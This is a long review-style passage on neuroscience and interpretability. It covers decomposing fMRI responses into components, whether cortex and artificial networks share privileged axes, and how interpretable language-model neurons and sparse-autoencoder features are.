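To name a component, the software retrieves the pictures for the six measured and ten predicted responses in which the component is strongest. One AI model writes a detailed caption for each picture. A language model then uses the captions to suggest several things that at least half of the pictures share, such as "skateboarder jumping" or "round objects".

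Doing this for every component would have been expensive, so the researchers did it only for the more than 10,000 components whose top pictures looked most alike. They then merged near-identical suggestions into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. For each picture, another model shortlisted 300 concepts, and a vision-language model judged which were clearly visible, with a second check on every yes.

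The software could then score any component against any concept without writing new captions. It takes the 0.2% of pictures that drive the component most strongly and calculates

score = c × (top pictures showing the concept) / (all top pictures)

The factor c raises the scores of rare concepts, at most doubling them. The software calculates one score from measured responses and one from predicted responses, then averages the two. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. To guard against chance matches, the researchers used half of the pictures to pair components with concepts and the other half to calculate the reported scores.

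The threshold is fairly lenient. If c is 2, a concept can pass by appearing in slightly more than a quarter of the top pictures, or by appearing in just over half of the top predicted pictures and none of the measured ones. The measured score depends on only 20 photographs (0.2% of 10,000), or ten after the split.

The table gives the average number of concepts per person that matched at least one component.

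| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses | With predicted responses, score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 87 | 16 |
| PCA | 20 | 79 | 11 |
| NMF | 19 | 62 | 10 |
| ICA | 12 | 207 | 35 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 105 | 219 | 51 |
| Sparse autoencoders and ICA | 105 | 250 | 58 |

The best combination matched about 19% of the dictionary. Sparse autoencoders did much better than the other methods on measured responses alone. With predicted responses, their lead over ICA at the usual threshold was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Sparse autoencoders also had far more components, and so more chances to match each concept.

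NMF's poor result is weak evidence against the food component, because that component came from a Bayesian version of NMF applied to the whole ventral pathway at once.

### What the large counts mean

The paper's abstract reports "thousands of interpretable patterns". A single sparse autoencoder setting produced 8,858 components with a score above 0.5, but the single-voxel baseline produced 5,905, so thousands of matches are possible without any decomposition. Above 0.8, the autoencoder produced 286 and the baseline 291. The sparse autoencoders' advantage is that their components cover more than twice as many different concepts.

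The counts also include a lot of repetition. The researchers removed a component if its voxel weights correlated above 0.5 with those of a better-scoring one. This rule misses duplicates whose weights are in different places, such as two neighbouring voxels that respond identically, or two compact components that cover separate patches of cortex and respond to the same pictures. With thousands of components and only a couple of hundred matched concepts, each concept must have dozens of components on average.

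The named components in the extrastriate body area include surfing, tennis, jumping, tooth-brushing and neckwear. The parahippocampal place area has separate components for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. Early visual areas matched few concepts, perhaps because their preferences are hard to put into everyday words.

COCO's creators collected its photographs to show 80 types of object, including surfboards, tennis rackets, toothbrushes, ties and frisbees. Photographs of frisbees usually show people leaping or stretching on grass, so a component called "frisbee" might respond to an outstretched body rather than to the frisbee. The food component had the same problem with plates and tables, and making progress on it took several new experiments. Nobody can run that many experiments for each of thousands of components, so the names are best treated as suggestions about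 what to test. Wasserman and colleagues agree that new findings need targeted experiments, and they have not yet tested any of the components with new scans.

### How much recurs across people

For each region, Wasserman and colleagues listed the concepts that matched at least one component in each person. To measure overlap within a group of people, they divided the number of concepts that everyone shared by the number found in at least one person. The average overlap between pairs of people ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across regions. The overlap among all eight people ranged from 0.35 in retrosplenial cortex, a scene region, to 0.61 in the extrastriate body area.

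The researchers compared these figures with the overlap after shuffling the regions between people. For pairs of people, the real overlap was significantly higher in only two of the nine regions tested, and for all eight people, it was higher in six. Much of the agreement therefore reflects concepts that the method finds in many regions, although some regions have characteristic concepts.

The overlap is also between the components' names rather than their response profiles, so two people can each have a component called "hands" even if the two components rank most photographs differently. To compare the components directly, the researchers took each one from the first participant and, in each region of the other participants' brains, found the component that shared the most top pictures with it. They describe the overlaps as modest, though these tended to be larger between regions with similar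 functions. They report averages by region, so it is unclear how many individual components recur. For the food study, Khosla and colleagues had required components to have matching profiles across people, and only five of their 20 passed.

The use of predicted responses weakens this comparison further. The participants saw mostly different photographs, so most of the top pictures they share presumably come from the predicted set. The same encoding model produced the predictions for all eight people. If it exaggerates how distinctive pictures of surfing are, it could do so for all of them, and the error would look like agreement between participants.

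### Can predictions import structure from a network?

Wasserman and colleagues write that their decompositions use no image features or labels, but this is strictly true only when they decompose measured responses. Decomposing predicted responses uses image features indirectly, because the encoding model makes its predictions from the features of DINOv2, an image network trained on a large collection of pictures.

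A simplified model shows how. Let F be a matrix with a row for each picture and a column for each network feature, and suppose that each voxel's predicted response is a weighted sum of the features:

D̂ = FM

M contains the voxels' weights. Now suppose that the network's features themselves break down into a few sparse components, F ≈ GH. Then

D̂ ≈ G(HM)

This has the same form as D ≈ RW. The response profiles in G come entirely from the network, and the brain data affect only the voxel weights, HM. If the network has a clear component for zebras, the predicted responses can have one too, even if the brain has no population of neurons that prefers them. The real encoding model is more complicated than a weighted sum but has a similar risk.

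Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, tested something close to this with the same encoding model. They removed all photographs containing one broad kind of object, such as animals, from the model's brain data. They then used the model's predicted responses to animal pictures to help train a decoder, which reconstructs pictures from brain activity, and tested it on real responses to animals. They repeated this for 12 kinds of object in four people.

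The decoder recovered 8.7% of the missing objects without the predicted responses, 21.8% with them, and 41.1% with real responses. The predictions helped even though the encoding model had no data from people looking at those kinds of objects. Predictions from an encoding model built on an untrained image network gave almost no benefit, so the information about the missing objects must have come largely from the image network's training.

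This shows that predicted responses can contain concepts that were absent from the brain data. But the decoder did better on real brain responses, so what the network added was at least partly correct. Predictions can help find candidates but can't serve as independent evidence for them.

The usual measure of an encoding model's accuracy, the correlation between predicted and measured responses, doesn't reveal this problem. Kim and colleagues found that adding other people's data without the missing concept raised this correlation by 0.060 but hardly helped the decoder. Adding other people's responses to the missing concept helped the decoder much more, but raised the correlation by only 0.007. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) makes the related point that two equally accurate models can give different predictions about which pictures would best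 drive a brain region.

BrainExplore's own tests show both the benefit and the risk of using predicted responses. In the first participant, ICA matched 0.8% of concepts when it was trained and scored on measured responses alone. Training it on both measured and predicted responses, but still scoring it only on measured ones, raised this to about 10%, so the predictions helped ICA find components that follow a concept in real brain activity. Including predicted responses in the scoring as well raised the figure to about 18%. This second rise may only mean that predictions are less noisy than scans, or it may mean that the network groups pictures more neatly than the brain does.

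Even the first improvement doesn't show that the components lie along the brain's preferred axes. If a region's voxels carry information about surfing, some weighted sum of their responses will track surfing, whether or not any neurons are selective for it. The label-guided search for a song component had the same weakness, which the single-electrode recordings helped to address.

### Prototypes learned from pictures alone

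*Prototypes of the Mind* takes its response profiles from a network openly. The method uses features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and learns 1,000 recurring visual patterns, called prototypes, from COCO pictures. It divides each picture into an 8-by-8 grid and describes each square as a mixture of at most 128 prototypes. Brain data come in only at the second stage, which predicts the voxel responses to a picture:

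r̂ = Mα + b

Here α lists how strongly each prototype is present in the picture, M contains each voxel's weight for each prototype, and b is a baseline. Contier and colleagues used the same kind of model with 66 dimensions taken from people's judgments.

The prototypes predicted responses in eight regions with an average correlation of 0.394, about 70% of the highest correlation that the noise in the scans allows. The original DINOv3 features reached 0.338. Prototypes showing faces, bodies and scenes had high weights in the regions that prefer those categories. In one participant, the four prototypes with the highest weights in each region gave only about half of the full model's correlation, so a short list of top prototypes leaves out much of what a region responds to.

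The paper also compares the prototypes with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same DINOv3 features. The comparison covers three regions and relies on looking at pictures for the five most heavily weighted prototypes and the five most heavily weighted autoencoder features. For the occipital face area, the top prototypes showed close-up faces, while the top autoencoder features mixed faces with text. The paper says the prototypes also predict brain responses better, but its results tables give no figures for the autoencoder.

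Sparse autoencoders did well in BrainExplore, but those decomposed brain responses and this one decomposed a network's features, so the two results don't contradict each other. The comparison here is also small and informal. A fairer one would score every feature from both methods with the same automatic procedure.

The paper edits pictures by changing their prototypes. Setting the face prototypes to zero removed faces from a picture, and strengthening them added features like eyes and mouths to objects. Strengthening them also increased the predicted response of face regions by 0.81 in relative terms, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. For bodies, the figures were 0.61 and 0.16.

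The paper calls these interventions causal, and they do show that the prototypes control what appears in the picture. They provide little evidence about the brain, because the same model picked out the face and body prototypes and predicted the larger responses. Showing the edited pictures to people in a scanner would test whether the brain responds as predicted. The pictures seem well suited to this, since each pair differs mainly in the feature under study.

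## Whether artificial networks have the same preferred axes as cortex

An encoding model can predict brain responses well from an artificial network's features even if the network organizes those features differently from the brain, because the model's weighted sum can mix the network's units in any proportions. Voxel decomposition assumes that some directions in the space of neural responses are special and is meant to find them, so it does depend on how the features are organized.

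Preferred axes, which most papers call privileged axes, are directions in the space of responses that single neurons or units line up with more often than expected by chance. Without them in cortex, a face component would be just one of several equally good ways to describe that space. If cortex does have preferred axes, it makes sense to ask whether networks trained on the same kinds of pictures or sounds develop the same ones.

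### Why the usual measures cannot tell

Most comparisons of brains and networks use one of two measures. Linear prediction fits each voxel's response as a weighted sum of network units and tests the fit on new pictures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how differently each system responds to every pair of pictures, then correlates the two sets of differences.

A toy example shows why neither measure detects preferred axes. System 2 is system 1 rotated by 45 degrees.

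| | Response to a face | Response to a scene |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System 1, unit 2 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2, unit 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| System 2, unit 2 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Only system 1 has a unit that responds exclusively to faces, but neither comparing distances nor linear prediction reveals this difference. The distance between the face and the scene is 1.41 in both systems, and 0.71 times the difference between system 2's units exactly gives the response of system 1's face unit.

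### Sparse Component Alignment step by step

Marvi and colleagues suspected that this blindness to rotation explained an odd result. The ventral, lateral and dorsal streams have different functions and different components, but networks trained only to recognize objects seemed to fit all three about equally well. The researchers therefore designed a measure called Sparse Component Alignment, which works as follows:

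1. Factorize each system's responses to a set of photographs with Bayesian NMF, using 20 components. For a network, the data matrix has a column for each unit instead of each voxel.
2. For each photograph, find the component with the highest response. Give each pair of photographs a 1 if they have the same top component and a 0 if they don't.
3. Do this for 50 runs of the factorization and average the results. A pair that shares a top component in 40 runs gets 0.8.
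4. Correlate the two systems' averages across all pairs of photographs.

If kₙ(i) is the top component for photograph i in run n, the average for photographs i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = (1/50) Σₙ [kₙ(i) = kₙ(j)]

where the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The 1,000 photographs that all the participants saw give 499,500 pairs. The method never has to decide which of a network's components corresponds to which of the brain's, because it compares only the pairs.

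In simulations, rotating the data by 2 to 9 degrees in more and more planes steadily lowered the score, but the rotated data remained very similar to the original under representational similarity analysis (RSA).

The method discards a lot of information. A photograph of a person eating counts towards either the face component or the food component, even if the two responses are nearly equal. The choice also depends on the components' scales, which the fit doesn't determine. The priors keep these scales roughly comparable, so the priors have some influence on the score.

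### What the scores show for the three streams

The table gives the scores for AlexNet, the image-recognition network also used in the food study. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Component Alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Linear prediction | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
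| Linear prediction, untrained network | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |

The network fits the dorsal stream best, and the other two streams equally well, when fit is measured by linear prediction. Sparse Component Alignment instead gives the ventral stream a score three to four times as high as the other two, whose scores are close to those of an untrained network. Five other trained networks, including vision transformers and networks trained without category labels, showed a similar pattern.

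RSA also ranks the ventral stream first, by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7, so Marvi and colleagues are only partly right that this difference is invisible to standard measures. The new measure shows a much wider gap.

Part of the gap could also come from the brain data. If the factorization is less stable in the lateral and dorsal streams, their averages will be noisier and correlate less with anything. Dividing each score by the agreement between two people's brains in the same stream would help rule this out.

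A linear score can mean little, since even the untrained network, with random weights, reached about half of the trained network's score in every stream. That half must come from the network's architecture and the statistics of the pictures.

The most awkward result concerns the components themselves. The researchers paired each network component with one brain component, choosing the pairing that gave the highest average correlation between response profiles:

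S = max over pairings of (1/20) Σⱼ corr(xⱼ, y_π(j))

Here π(j) is the brain component paired with network component j. If the network and the ventral stream had the same axes, this score should be high for the ventral stream. It was only modest in all three streams.

The mismatch may be explained by how the score is calculated and which images the networks were trained on. The score averages over all 20 components, but only five of the ventral ones were consistent even between people. The networks also had components for faces, scenes, words and various animals, whereas Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher had found no animal component in cortex. The networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of animal, so training favors separating them.

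A high score for Sparse Component Alignment requires only that two systems sort photographs into similar groups, even if their components rank the photographs within and between those groups quite differently. The paper concludes that networks share axes of tuning with neurons in the ventral stream, but it is safer to say that networks and neurons group photographs similarly. When the researchers inspected the top pictures for the network components, the components also seemed to follow visual similarity more than meaning.

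### Axes shared between people and between networks

A broader study by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, supports the existence of preferred axes. They examined several kinds of neural data and artificial networks trained on natural pictures or other natural stimuli. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense.

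The agreement between individuals matters most for voxel decomposition because it doesn't involve a network. If tuning were arbitrary, a brain area could hold the same information in two people, and even have the same distances between its responses to different pictures, while their neurons were tuned in unrelated ways.

The researchers also found that these axes require fewer active neurons, reduce the wiring to later areas, and generalize better under biologically realistic constraints. In the toy example, a later area that detects faces needs a connection to only one unit in system 1, but to both units in system 2.

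Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that networks develop category-selective units without any information about which categories matter to humans. This bears on an old explanation of category selectivity, that cortex has special responses to faces, places and food because these things matter so much to people. The network result implies that importance for survival is not necessary for this kind of selectivity, though it may still affect which categories get the most cortex.

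Recordings from inside the human brain offer some support at a finer scale than fMRI. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes recording channels whose response rose or fell along one direction in a network's feature space. In the fusiform gyrus, 41% of the visually responsive channels on the left and 44% on the right did so. One of them followed a change from natural to artificial objects. However, the study found each direction by regression, which can select any direction in the network's space. The result therefore shows that the network contains the information these channels respond to, but it doesn't show that any of the network's units follow the same axes.

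The same problem limits tests that use the 2015 speech and music components as targets for audio networks, such as those in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*. If a weighted sum of a network's units predicts the music component, some direction in the network's activation space tracks that component, but the network may have no single unit, or component of its own, that does.

*Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks* is more relevant because it reports music selectivity in single units. To be evidence of a preferred axis, such units should be more common than after a random rotation of the same layer. A more direct test would be to play the 165 sounds to an audio network, decompose its responses without labels, and see whether speech and music components appear.

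### How activation functions make some axes special

Nothing in a purely linear network favors one set of axes over another. If one layer's output is rotated, different weights in the next layer can undo the rotation and keep the network's final output the same.

Activation functions change this because they act on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, so two units with inputs of 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The result depends on which axes the units use, so the choice of axes can make a task easier or harder.

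Neurons have a similar nonlinearity, since their firing rates cannot be negative. Srivastava and colleagues therefore suggest that cortex and artificial networks might have preferred axes for the same reason.

They tested whether the axes help by training 180 small networks to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. The training also pushed one layer of each network to be either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible. They measured similarity with the method from *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), which is sensitive to the tuning of single units.

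Of the networks, 100 used the AlexNet design and 80 used MyrtleCNN. Judging by the statistics, each group had ten networks per layer. For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference were more accurate than those trained away from it (p < 0.0001), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

This fits the idea that some axes are better than others, but the comparison mixes several effects. Training a network towards a good reference gives it extra guidance from a network that can already do the task, while training it away from that reference makes it avoid a representation known to work. The similarity measure also depends on the population's overall geometry, not just its axes, so reducing similarity could remove useful information along with the shared tuning.

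A cleaner test would change only the axes and keep the geometry fixed, for example by rotating a trained layer before its activation function, freezing it, and retraining only the later layers. Any drop in accuracy would then have to come from the change of axes. Networks trained with no similarity goal would show whether training for similarity to cortex improved accuracy or training against it reduced accuracy.

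### A proof that hard tasks force shared axes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) approach the question mathematically. They start from the idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so two networks that solve it are more likely to resemble each other.

Two networks' representations can be weakly or strongly aligned. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one representation into the other, much as in linear prediction, so the two can be aligned even if one is rotated relative to the other. Strong alignment rules out such rotation because each unit in one network must have a partner in the other with the same response, apart from its scale.

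Their first theorem shows that the difference disappears under certain conditions. Let z be the inputs to a layer's ReLU units in network A, and suppose that the corresponding inputs in network B are Tz + a. Suppose the inputs to the next layer are also related by a linear map, T′, and a constant, a′. Then

W_B ρ(Tz + a) + b_B = T′[W_A ρ(z) + b_A] + a′

where ρ is ReLU, and W and b are each network's weights and constants for the next layer.

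ReLU bends at zero. The right-hand side therefore bends wherever the input to one of A's units crosses zero, and the left-hand side bends wherever the input to one of B's units does. The two sides are equal, so they must bend in the same places. Each unit in A must then have a corresponding unit in B whose input is zero for exactly the same stimuli, which means the two inputs must be multiples of each other.

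This argument works only for units that the task actually uses. Their inputs have to cross zero for some stimuli, and the next layer has to read their output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units in a layer with which a network of a given design can solve it. If the layer has d units, then

share of matched axes ≥ m/d

A task that needs at least 60 used units in a layer of 100 therefore guarantees that at least 60% of the axes match.

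The theorem assumes that two neighbouring layers are already weakly aligned. A second result explains why they might be. If two networks agree at their last layer and have no redundant units, they also agree at the earlier layers, except for a set of parameter values so small that randomly chosen values would never fall in it.

Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment with trained AlexNet-like networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Responses in corresponding layers were close to linearly related across networks before each activation function, less so after it, and more so again before the next one.

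Exact agreement never happens in practice, so the paper also gives a version that allows for error. The error can grow at each layer as it passes backwards. If it could double at each layer, the squared error in the formula could grow by up to a factor of 1,024 over five layers, and the result might then guarantee nothing. The researchers have not yet calculated the relevant constants for real networks.

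Applying the theory to cortex is harder still. Nobody knows whether the brain is minimal in the required sense, although Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour this because spare neurons use energy. The theorems compare two solutions to the same task, while the brain does much more than label photographs. The linear scores in the table above are also far from perfect agreement, even allowing for noisy scans. The proof gives a good reason to expect shared axes between similar networks, but evidence that cortex shares them still has to come from measurements.

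The theory also predicts where in a network preferred axes should appear. A transformer, the design behind most language models, carries information forward in a running total called the residual stream. Two kinds of block add to it: attention blocks, which combine information from different positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain ordinary units with activation functions. Yamins and Nayebi find that the units inside the MLPs should have preferred axes but the residual stream should not. They argue that an earlier study found little axis alignment between vision transformers because it tested the residual stream.

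### Shared dimensions without shared axes

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, also found strong similarities between networks and the brain, but of a different kind. They reduced each network layer to its principal components, which they called dimensions. They then used linear regression to measure how well other networks, and the brain responses of the eight NSD participants, could predict each dimension.

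The analysis covered more than 200,000 dimensions. Some networks differed only in their starting weights, some in architecture (19 designs trained on the same task), and some in training task (nine tasks for the same design). Most dimensions appeared in only one network. A small minority appeared in nearly all the networks, and brain responses predicted these best.

Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these were much more weakly linked to the brain. Learning therefore matters, but the exact task and architecture seem to matter little. This finding goes beyond Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, which concern networks that solve the same task.

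Universal dimensions don't have to be preferred axes, because rotating a layer's units doesn't change how its principal components respond to the pictures. Two networks could share every universal dimension even if their units had completely different tuning. Chen and Bonner got similar results with a one-to-one mapping instead of regression, but they were still predicting principal components, not individual units.

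Their results may help explain why it is hard to tell networks apart with standard measures. Keeping fewer than ten of a network's most universal dimensions hardly changed its RSA score with the brain. If a few common dimensions largely determine the score, networks that differ in most other respects will get similar scores.

However, not every aspect of a representation is universal. *Why all roads don’t lead to Rome* (2025) found that self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, had a scale-free geometry, in which variance falls off regularly across dimensions with no natural cut-off. Fine-tuning the networks for a specific task removed this pattern. The paper concludes that geometry depends on a system's computational objective.

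### Single neurons in language models

If activation functions create preferred axes, single units should often be understandable. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought they were not, because many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions.

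Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. The essay begins with InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, but no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the problem came from design flaws and weak tools, not from superposition.

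The essay also examines Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some functions that seemed unrelated had a common origin. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

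Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The food component raised the second problem too. A broad enough label can make almost any set of examples look unified, so the label has to predict new cases.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested labels in this way on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles a neuron's preferred topic. More impressively, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything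 in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The team also found that only a few neurons matter at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% on each pass raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this measurement on 23 open models and found that a smaller percentage can still mean more neurons. For the same 2.9% increase in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many per token. The full computation may therefore become harder to follow in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

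Other researchers have broader doubts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processing. Many neurons could still have clear labels, because knowing what a unit responds to is only a small part of knowing how thousands of them produce an answer.

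Interpretable neurons are evidence of preferred axes only if they are easier to interpret than most other directions in the same space. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders. This supports the idea that the neurons' axes are preferred, since sparse autoencoders can learn other directions but did not find a sparser set.

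In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do instead of what activates them. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers.

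One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases its output adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated topics.

The 1% figure supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's claim that most poles have one main function, since a neuron could contribute different concepts in different sentences. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also tested what the outputs do by using neurons' output vectors to steer models. The vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

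Nothing similar is available for the components in human cortex. Researchers have named them almost entirely by the sounds and pictures that drive them, and fMRI does not show what a population of neurons sends to the next area. A component that responds to both pizza and warm-coloured clutter looks mixed when judged by its inputs, as the "John" neuron does, but it might still send later areas a single, consistent signal.

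## What voxel decomposition can teach about sparse autoencoders

Researchers may not need to decompose a network's activity where single neurons are easy to interpret. But much of the work on language models concerns the residual stream, which in theory has no preferred axes. Researchers usually decompose it with sparse autoencoders, a method that Wasserman and colleagues borrowed for brain scans.

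The argument for using a sparse autoencoder depends on superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a layer's activity as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A space with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. Reading out one feature will then pick up interference from others.

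A single unit can be enough to carry two features if both are rare. Suppose that two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are usually zero and sometimes positive, and that the unit's activity is

h = f₁ − f₂

If the features vary equally, the best linear estimate of f₁ captures only half its variance, because f₂ causes half the variation in h. ReLU does much better because, when just one feature is active, ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. Mistakes happen only when both are active, which becomes very uncommon as the features get rarer.

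Shi and colleagues point out that a unit's response to unrelated things does not prove superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular axes that are rotated away from the units' axes, each unit can respond to both features, even though there are no more features than units.

### The same equation with different assumptions

For networks, a sparse autoencoder works as it did for brain scans, with a layer's units in place of voxels. It turns the layer's activity, x, into a long list of feature activations, z, and rebuilds it as x̂, a weighted sum of feature directions. The standard version minimizes the average over many inputs of

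‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Many recent versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations for each input. Apart from an added constant, the model again approximates D as RW, with the feature activations in R and the directions in W.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues describe their 2015 voxel decomposition algorithm as closely related to ICA and to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s to explain the responses of cells in visual cortex. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) places sparse autoencoders in the same family. These methods look for similar things, because a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally large is both sparse and far from Gaussian.

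But voxels and network units mix signals for different reasons. A voxel mixes populations because the scanner is coarse, so a finer instrument could in principle separate them. A network unit is already the smallest thing to record, so if it carries several features, the network itself has combined them and a better instrument won't help. The weights also differ. A voxel can't contain a negative amount of a population, so it is sensible to assume that its weights are non-negative. This is a poor assumption for networks, where a feature can lower a unit's activity, as f₂ does in the example.

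The two methods also differ greatly in the number of components they use. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used six for 11,065 voxels, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer with 2,304 dimensions. When there are only six components, the data largely determine the space they span, leaving mainly the choice of axes. An autoencoder with 32 times as many features as dimensions can span the whole space in infinitely many ways, so the choice of features depends almost entirely on sparsity.

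Finally, the two methods differ in what is sparse. The 2015 method looked for non-Gaussian weights, and those it found were sparse across voxels. A component could still respond to any number of sounds, and the four acoustic components responded substantially to every category. An autoencoder is trained to have few features active for each input, but a feature's direction can involve every unit. The two methods therefore probably miss different things. The 2015 method could easily miss a population spread evenly through auditory cortex, even if it responded only to whistling. An autoencoder would have more trouble with something like loudness, which has some value for every sound. The food and song studies are closer to autoencoders in this respect because both favoured small responses.

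### Tests with counterparts in both fields

The tests used to confirm brain components are a useful checklist for autoencoder features. Few sources directly compare brain components with autoencoder features. Wasserman and colleagues took the method from networks and applied it to brains, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares false positives in fMRI with those in interpretability research. Most of the pairings in the table are inferences from separate studies.

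| Test | Brains | Networks | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Same components in different people | Same features from different random starts | Inference |
| Control system | No food component in early visual cortex | Same analysis of a network with random weights | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for fMRI in general |
| Matched stimuli | Synthetic sounds, food without its usual setting | Text with a feature's favourite words but a different meaning | Inference |
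| Finer detail | Electrodes instead of voxels | Larger dictionaries of features | Inference |
| Intervention | Not part of the voxel studies | Changing a feature and checking the output | No counterpart |

### Do the same features come back?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds it.

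Two runs of the autoencoder shared only 42% of their features in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these features had good descriptions. One, whose description scored 0.91 out of 1, responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, but its closest match in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activity but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

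A larger study is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the other runs. These results are not directly comparable with the 42% figure, because the model and dictionary size differed and the test for a match was easier to pass. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

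The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random sets of stable features with removing sets of unstable ones four times as large, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. To test whether this could happen with real features, the researchers built artificial data from 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself much better than chance.

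This is the rotation problem again, limited to one part of the space. The data determine the plane but not the axes within it, so the axes differ from run to run. An unstable feature may therefore reflect real structure and still be a bad unit to name. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

Two runs of a sparse autoencoder on one network are more like the 50 factorization runs that Khosla and colleagues made on each person's data than like results from two people. A second network, trained separately, is a better counterpart to a second person, and the evidence for shared axes between networks is relevant to that comparison. Repeated runs can show that a result depends on the starting point, but they can't reveal an error built into the objective.

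Gerasimov and colleagues also tried something like the consensus procedure from the food study. They pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief tuning, it reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. This seems like a sensible default, though training several autoencoders takes more compute than training one.

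### What a random network can imitate

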